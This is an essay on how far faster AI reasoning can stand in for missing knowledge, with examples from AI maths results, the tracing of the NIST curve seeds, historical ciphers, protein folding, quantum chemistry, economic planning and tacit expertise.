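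Ranking problems by mentions measures their fame, not their difficulty, and the count leaves out failed attempts. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI does well mainly at finding counterexamples, which a fast machine can search for by trying one case after another. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

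For one large batch of problems, we know roughly how many an AI attempted. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of all the problems it attempted. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top subscription service.

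The 3,600 or so failures are hard to interpret. Some problems may have needed another ten hours, others may have needed a new idea, and a few may have answers that don't follow from the usual axioms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems its model failed to solve.

Solving problems doesn't necessarily reduce the number left unsolved. Jason Willems tracks a database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Since his first snapshot, the number of resolved problems has risen by 224, taking the resolved share from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent. But the database also grew by 229 problems, so the number unresolved rose from 640 to 645. A reasoner that tried to work out all its answers in advance would also have to answer new questions as they were added.

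These results show that many answers followed from what mathematicians already knew. They don't isolate the effect of speed, because the 2026 models had both better training and more computation than earlier ones. Nobody knows how many of these theorems a 2024 model could have proved if it had run a million times faster.

### The seed numbers behind a cryptographic standard

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, one puzzle in American cryptography looked like a case of lost records. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that each curve started from an arbitrary number called a seed. A public function named SHA-1 scrambled the seed, and the output determined some of the curve's parameters.

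This procedure makes it very hard to pick a curve first and then find a seed that produces it. But someone could try seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness, so the origin of the seeds mattered. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor.

Steve Weis asked NIST for its records on the origin of the elliptic curve seeds, and in 2019 the agency replied that it had none, as the letters in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* show. The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that the seeds came from scrambling a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, didn't remember the details either. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year Valsorda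 offered a bounty of about $12,000 to anyone who could recover the original phrases.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to find out where the seeds came from, without giving it any hints. It took less than half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how:

1. Claude set aside the story about the joke and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It wrote a scanner to compare 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds.
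2. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero. This had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident, and it pointed to lrand48, a generator that came with the C programming language.
3. The generator computes its outputs from a hidden internal state. The seeds of the most widely used curves preserve only part of each output, so Claude used a method from number theory to reconstruct the state from these fragments.
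4. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value. For ten seeds, this value was a clock time between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most popular curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

The published seeds made it possible to check the answer. Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* reports that each state Claude recovered regenerates all 160 bits of its seed. The generator accepts only 2³² starting values, or about 4 billion. Even if a run could have stopped at any of its first 10,000 candidates, there would be only about 2⁴⁵ combinations of starting value and stopping point, so the chance that any of the wrong ones would reproduce a given 160-bit seed is about 1 in 2¹¹⁵. Valsorda confirmed the result. The bounty, by then $36,864, will go to a non-profit.

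Once someone suspects the right generator, the search is small. A year has about 32 million seconds, and testing 10,000 candidates for each second takes about 300 billion checks, which an ordinary computer can finish in hours. So for 25 years people had lacked an idea, not a record or a powerful computer. A fast reasoner has an advantage here because it can try many ideas and discard the bad ones quickly, and in this case it also did better by ignoring what the only witness said.

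If the programmer had chosen each seed by tossing 160 coins, no computation could have traced the seeds, just as none can recover the key of a one-time pad.

Claude couldn't explain the seed of a curve called B-163, or how the NSA chose the base point, another parameter, for four of the other curves. It is also unclear why the program, in its search for P-256, passed over candidate 876, which also met all the requirements. Somebody may still work out the reason. But if it was a quirk of a program that no longer exists, and it affected the surviving numbers only through that one omission, several explanations would fit equally well.

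### Old ciphers

AFP reported in October 2026, in *'Mixed feelings'*, that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. These ciphers had also looked like lost niche knowledge, because everyone who held the keys is dead. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

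With the seeds, Claude could compare its guesses with a published number, but a code-breaker with an old letter has to check guesses against the letter itself. That normally works if the letter is longer than the cipher's unicity distance. General knowledge also helps, because a letter from 1809 should contain the French of the period and mention officers and towns that fit the campaign. A model that has read a lot of history can use this knowledge without having seen the key.

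Many old military and diplomatic ciphers replaced whole words and names with numbers. If 412 appears thirty times in different sentences, a solver can probably work out what it means. If 731 appears once, in "we expect 731 on Tuesday", it could be any of several generals. With more thought, the solver may be able to rank them by probability, but needs another letter in the same code or a record of who arrived on Tuesday to be sure.

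### Protein structures

For the seeds and ciphers, calculation made up for records that people couldn't find. Protein researchers have mostly had the opposite problem. Known physics largely determines the answers, but calculating them takes so long that researchers measured them instead.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme and found that it refolded by itself when they restored suitable conditions. For proteins like this one, the amino acid sequence and the laws of physics together determine the shape, so a reasoner that knows both needs only enough computation to predict it.

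Direct calculation can predict the shapes of small proteins. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated 12 of them atom by atom on Anton, a supercomputer the company had designed for this purpose, and the simulated proteins folded into shapes close to the measured ones. The largest had only about 80 amino acids, while many proteins have several hundred and fold far more slowly. The simulations also relied on formulas for the forces between atoms that chemists had adjusted to fit experiments.

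AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, avoided most of this calculation. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. At $100,000 per structure, a commonly quoted average, those measurements would have cost about $17 billion.

To predict a protein's folded shape, AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If a change at position 20 tends to come with a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. Its developers, John Jumper and his colleagues, reported in 2021 that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

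AlphaFold is fair evidence for optimism about speed, because existing data held answers that nobody had extracted. It may not even have needed all of that data. The OpenFold project, which rebuilt the program as open software, found that training on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training data, gave nearly the same accuracy. But researchers still had to measure thousands of proteins before anyone could predict the rest this way. Without those measurements, a reasoner would have had to be fast enough to calculate the structures from physics.

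Even with unlimited speed, a reasoner wouldn't always be able to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Some proteins have no fixed shape, and others change shape when they bind to another molecule. Prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, can take a normal or a harmful form with the same sequence. In these cases, a reasoner also needs to know about the protein's surroundings and history.

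### Known equations in quantum chemistry

The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. On this view, most of the uncertainty in chemistry was logical.

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. On a coarse grid of 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. Because the electrons affect one another, an exact description needs a number for every combination of positions. That is 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so with this method a million-fold speed-up would let a chemist add two electrons.

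Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces all those combinations with the overall density of the electrons. In a simple version called LDA, the running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW grows roughly as the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, the times for larger systems are:

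| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A million-fold speed-up would cut the 19,000 years to a week, but the answer would still be approximate. Engineers often want to know a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. LDA often makes the gap too small by a factor of two or more. A refined version of GW comes much closer, but it was still off by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. The equations already imply the gap, but nobody can finish the calculation, so an engineer who needs to be within 1 per cent makes a crystal and measures it.

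A fast reasoner might find a better approximation. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that an efficient method for every possible system of electrons would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are hard even for quantum computers, which is fairly good evidence that no such method exists. But engineers care about particular materials, which may be much easier than the worst case. For those, the evidence against an efficient method is largely that attempts to find one have failed, as it was for 3SUM.

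All of this concerns a perfect crystal, but real silicon contains impurities. One phosphorus atom for every ten million silicon atoms multiplies the number of free electrons several hundred thousand times at room temperature. An engineer can't calculate from Dirac's equations how much phosphorus a particular piece of silicon contains.

### Thinking and experiments in AI research

In AI research, an experiment is a computation. When a laboratory trains a model to test a new method, it already has the program and the data, which determine the result apart from small hardware effects. The uncertainty is therefore logical, but usually nobody can predict the result well without running the program. If AI systems did a million times as much research thinking while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, how much faster would research go?

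Economists would answer with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both equal to 1 at the start. A standard formula is

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If L increases a million-fold while K stays fixed, output rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2 but less than doubles when σ is ½. Extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments without limit when σ is above 1, but the shortage limits progress when σ is below 1.

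Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from 2014 to 2024 on how the mix of computing and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with prices. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes. A second version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, gave a σ of about zero, meaning that extra researchers would add nothing without extra computing.

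The same data can lead to both results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. They have switched heavily to the cheaper input, and σ is 2 (the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 10). But suppose training a leading model also takes 100 times as much computing as before. Each full-sized experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to pay, and each researcher can run only as many as before. The companies haven't switched at all in response to the price of experiments, so σ is zero.

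Which version is more accurate depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a method that works in a small model usually works in a large one, they can keep their experiments small, and the baseline is more reasonable. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought made this argument in 2025, and added that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If important effects appear only in large models, the second version is better. The data cover four companies over about a decade and include nothing like a million-fold increase in thinking, so neither estimate is a good guide to what a very fast reasoner could do.

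### Questions that leave no record

People who ask a model to trace a mysterious number and fail rarely write about it, so successes are more likely to become known. If 1,000 people tried such puzzles and 30 succeeded, the public would hear about the 30, regardless of whether the other 970 puzzles were unanswerable or needed only another hour of work.

Similar biases affect lists of mathematical problems. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the AI results up to July 2026 as an existence proof, in that they show AI can make important contributions but leave other questions open. Epoch AI therefore compiled a set of open problems, graded by importance, to track progress. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than most single successes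 because, as thezvi points out, people named it as a test long before any AI could attempt it.

A few projects publish their failures. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for AI agents and has a "graveyard" page for failed attempts. It reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some of the proofs correctly answer questions that were stated wrongly.

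The cause of a failure can also be unclear outside mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The essay argues that physics ultimately needs experiments to choose between theories that are all possible on paper. The attempt may have failed for lack of such experiments, but existing measurements could also favour a theory that neither the researcher nor the model found.

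People can also overestimate how much is unknowable. Before October 2026, they might well have thought the origin of the seeds could never be known, because the agency had no documents and the main witness was dead.

Still, the puzzles that become famous are probably easier to solve by computation than most missing facts. The seeds appeared in a public standard and the general's letter survived, so there was evidence to work from. A letter burned in 1809 would not be on Tomokiyo's list. No list includes what a repair crew did to a girder in the 1970s, because the council doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

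## Dispersed and unwritten knowledge: the planning debate and studies of expertise

For much of the twentieth century, economists argued over whether a central planning office could run a whole economy, deciding what every factory should make and what everything should cost. Some thought the main obstacle was the size of the calculation. Others thought the office would never have the right facts, such as what one crew did to one girder. Historians call this the socialist calculation debate, and it is an early version of the dispute over whether faster reasoning can remove uncertainty.

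### Solving the equations of an economy

Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone showed how to describe a well-run socialist economy with simultaneous equations whose solution gives a price for every good. In the 1930s, Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when buyers want more than producers supply and lowering it when they want less. In 1967, he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age and wrote that computers had made his reply much simpler, because they could solve the equations in less than a second.

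Lange was optimistic about the computers of 1967. Solving n linear equations by the ordinary method takes about ⅔n³ steps, or roughly 700 million for a thousand equations, which would have taken the fastest machine in 1967 about four minutes. A large supercomputer could now solve ten million equations in about 11 minutes. If planners treat the same product in 10,000 different places as 10,000 different goods, the time rises to about 20 million years. A million-fold speed-up would cut that to about 20 years, and better methods could cut it much further, since most goods depend directly on only a few others. Real economies also involve nonlinear equations, which can be much harder to solve, but faster machines still strengthen Lange's side of this argument.

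Faster calculation can't correct for outdated figures, as an example with a single market shows. Suppose that at a price of £p, households want 120 − 10p thousand roof tiles a week and factories supply 20p thousand, so supply matches demand at £4. Planners who start at £2 find that households want 100,000 tiles while factories make only 40,000, so they raise the price and reach £4 after a few more attempts. A computer with these figures finds £4 at once. Then a storm damages roofs, and households want 180 − 10p thousand. The price that balances supply and demand is now £6, but a computer with the old figures will still produce £4, however fast it is. At that price, households want 140,000 tiles and factories make only 80,000.

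### What the planner doesn't know

Hayek's better-known objection is that nobody could ever have all the information a planner needs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that for someone who did have it, "the problem which remains is purely one of logic". But he thought it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces that different people hold. Joseph Schumpeter had argued that once consumers value finished goods, the values of the materials follow automatically. Hayek answered that they follow only for a mind that also knows the supply of every material. The question is information-limited for any actual planner, though it would be compute-limited for such a mind.

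Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is local. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers will leave half empty, and an estate agent by knowing which houses are briefly available. A planner would not learn that a particular ship has room on Thursday by studying shipping in general, however long they spent on it.

This knowledge also keeps changing, and faster calculation lets planners act on more recent facts. Suppose factory reports take three days to reach the planners, the calculation takes 30 days, and the orders take two days to go out. Every order is then based on facts that are 35 days old. A million-fold speed-up cuts the calculation to about three seconds, so the facts are five days old. Faster calculation can't reduce those five days, just as it can't shorten the rounds of an experiment.

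Hayek added that such knowledge can't enter into statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. This is partly a problem of capacity, since planners who can read only a few pages a day need totals. A fast reasoner could read every order and delivery note separately, but it would still miss whatever nobody wrote down.

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (2002) also described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. For example, nobody, including the households themselves, may know what households will pay for a new kind of tile until a seller offers it to them. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, treats using knowledge that people already have and creating new knowledge as two separate things that markets are supposed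 to do. A fast reasoner that collected everything people know today would still lack the knowledge that markets have yet to create. If it simulated households, the results would only reflect its own assumptions, as with simulated rust.

A reasoner usually can't work backwards from public prices to the local facts behind them. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek admired this arrangement because users don't need to know the cause. But if both causes lead to the same price, nobody can tell from the price alone which one happened.

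### AI and the planning debate

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that a firm can send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process much more data. Only the second resembles a speed-up.

They use a mathematical model of a firm with N branches, of which headquarters can keep track of K. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates it with other branches, and let α be the fraction of its value that the manager could achieve alone. If the branches are alike and managers' knowledge can move to headquarters, central control is sure to be better when

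λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about six times more valuable to justify central control if headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés, but only 1.2 times if it can keep track of all of them. So greater capacity greatly strengthens the case for central control. But in another version of the model, where managers can't hand over what they know, they should keep control of their cafés even with no limit on what headquarters can process.

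Their historical examples also depend on new information. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer numbers. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, which let headquarters see the sales of each item. Without the link, a faster computer at headquarters would not have revealed what any store had sold that morning.

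Other economists doubt parts of the argument. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters also has unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could pass this to local owners, who might then manage without headquarters. Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, takes Hayek's remark about statistics to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with dispersed information. That claim is too strong, because a language model can learn from individual letters and messages, which aren't statistics. It is more convincing for knowledge that people never write down.

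### Skills that people can't explain

Some of this knowledge is unwritten because the people who have it can't put it into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and remarked that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to lean has to steer into a curve, and for a given lean the radius of the curve must grow with the square of the speed. At a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres at 5 metres per second and 3.6 metres at half that speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and it wouldn't help them much, because they couldn't do the calculation fast enough to keep their balance.

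A much faster reasoner could finish the calculations for balancing a bicycle in time if it had sensors to measure the lean and the speed. The sociologist Harry Collins similarly argued in 2007 that a rider on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, might manage to balance by following written instructions. Speed can therefore replace tacit knowledge that people need only because they think too slowly to use the rules.

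Faster reasoning can't replace all unwritten knowledge. Cycling in traffic, for example, depends partly on local habits, such as who gives way to whom. In a review of a 2010 book by Collins, Taber explains that Collins locates this kind of knowledge in society, not in individuals. A newcomer has to learn it by watching people or joining in, and the habits may be different in the next city.

### Building a laser from written instructions

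*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied how scientists pass on tacit knowledge by following seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the first one in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

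Several of the scientists Collins spoke to had tried to build a working TEA laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. Those who did build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had moved staff between the two laboratories. Their informants had all built one themselves. Scientists described two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

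These contacts supplied some information that people had held back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something but never gives enough detail for others to do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask left without the most useful details.

Often the experts didn't know which details mattered. For one laser design, the source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing the fact that rough shapes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

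A fast enough reasoner might have worked out that a banister rail would do, since the answer follows in principle from the physics of electricity and gases. So more computation could probably have supplied some of what looked like missing craft knowledge. But the calculation also needs facts about the particular apparatus. One expert saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought hardly mattered and would have had little reason to mention.

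Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins acknowledges that this new experimental field was unusually well suited to his argument. He also accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one had a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians had theirs.

### The cost of learning without a teacher

Rediscovery can take much longer than six months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes the measurement of a sapphire crystal's quality factor, or Q, which is higher the longer the crystal rings once set vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million about 20 years earlier, but Western laboratories couldn't get above about 50 million. In June 1999 a Moscow physicist spent a week working with a group in Glasgow, and together they measured a Q of more than 100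 million.

The visitor hung the crystal from a very short loop of fine silk thread, which he greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He would make tiny changes to the set-up for days before he believed a result. The Glasgow group had been pumping out the air for two and a half hours before each run, and he halved this time by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. Working with him shortened each attempt and showed the group what to try next, whereas thinking faster would still have left them waiting for the pump.

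Tacit knowledge only partly explains the 20-year delay, because the Cold War had also kept the two groups of scientists apart. An Australian group reported its own replication in July 1999, so the visit wasn't strictly necessary. Collins suggests that experimenters should publish how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to keep trying. This would add a few lines to each article.

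Machines can learn some skills from recordings without anyone stating the rules. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant trained on past conversations raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. The company already had records of those conversations, but to capture how a foreman judges a girder by tapping it, somebody would have to record him tapping hundreds of girders and then measure the rust in each one.

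Those measurements matter because experts can be wrong. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research showing that practice produces skill only where people get good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get it, but parole officers and stockbrokers mostly don't, and their judgements are correspondingly poor. Sotala also describes a forecasting tournament whose best amateurs predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified reports. The amateurs still had the news to draw on, and part of their advantage may come from the way the organisers combined forecasts. Even so, private information sometimes helps less than the people who have it think.

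### Accumulated content or a few insights

If skill consists mostly of a huge number of small facts, a fast reasoner that lacks them will be slow to become capable. If skill rests on a few general insights, the reasoner might find them by thinking. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, in blog posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. The team had understood the key ideas long before most people, but it never became dramatically more productive than others and lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from many builders and users. He thinks minds and cities also need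 many small improvements, and that nobody will suddenly improve either with one grand theory.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on insights and on the brain's general algorithms. Someone who discovers calculus, for instance, can then solve many physics problems with far less work. He also notes that chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. On this view, a learner without the right algorithms can't take in such knowledge.

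Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. In 1991, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had defended the "knowledge principle", that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to a task. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat blamed the slow progress of AI on computers' lack of the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be able to do almost nothing. Hanson replied that the same treatment would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

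In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI systems built on researchers' own knowledge are repeatedly outperformed by systems that use general methods, such as search and learning, with more computation. He cited chess, Go and speech recognition as examples.

Language models have since shown that Yudkowsky and Sutton were right about hand-written facts, since a general learning method succeeded where decades of data entry had not. But the models learned from trillions of words that people had written, far more than Lenat's team ever entered, so the knowledge principle has held up better than Cyc. Li found that obscure facts take up room in a model, while reasoning skill keeps getting more compact, which suggests that the two sides were describing different abilities. A reasoner can discover calculus by thinking, and AlphaZero worked out chess strategy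 from the rules, but neither method would reveal the welded plate under the bridge.

### Knowledge that people guard

The AI researcher Jason Wei names private knowledge in *What's left for humans?* as one advantage people will keep over AI. Sellers of expensive houses often don't advertise them, matchmakers rely on what people tell them in confidence, and venture capitalists depend on knowing the right people early. Wei expects machines to gain access to some of this knowledge, but he sees no way for AI to win where people closely guard the critical parts.

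Wei is right that thinking won't reveal an unadvertised house, although public records may offer clues about who is likely to sell. But people rarely guard such knowledge from everyone. The seller wants a buyer to hear about the house, and an agent will tell a client who seems serious. Nearly every laboratory in Collins's laser study preferred to share information with those who had something to offer in return. A reasoner that could offer money, useful advice or secrets of its own might learn a good deal. It is least likely to learn things that lose their value once others know them, such as a price difference that a trader has noticed.

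### Asking, searching and hiring

So far we have mostly assumed that the reasoner has only the knowledge it started with. If it can search, it is no longer seriously limited by lacking facts that are in open archives. If it can also pay people, it can send someone to fetch drawings from a council basement or take gauge readings under a bridge. It may not need the knowledge itself if it can buy what that knowledge is used to make. One British laboratory that failed to build a TEA laser bought one from a Canadian firm.

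Asking people what they know is slow, because an hour of conversation contains only about 9,000 words however quickly the listener thinks. Many copies of a reasoner could interview many people at once, but the answers may be false. Soviet factory managers often understated what they could produce, because planners tended to raise the next year's target for any factory that did well. A fast reasoner could catch some of these lies by comparing a manager's figures with deliveries of coal and steel. But it couldn't make anyone reveal a fact that leaves no other trace, and some people will refuse however much money they are offered.

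Others are willing to help but aren't aware of everything they know. Collins lists several reasons. An expert may not realise that a detail matters, or may be paying attention to different things from the learner. Some skills need pointing or touch to explain, and people can use others, such as forming sentences in their native language, without knowing how they do it. Hiring the expert to do the work, or watching them do it, often avoids these problems, but it takes as long as the work itself.

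The retired foreman might be glad to talk about the bridge, but if he were asked whether anything unusual had ever happened to it, he could truthfully say no, because his crew welded plates onto girders all the time in the 1970s. A reasoner that had prepared its questions carefully would ask about lorries and welding, and might learn about the plates. If it asked about a different girder, he might never think to mention this one.
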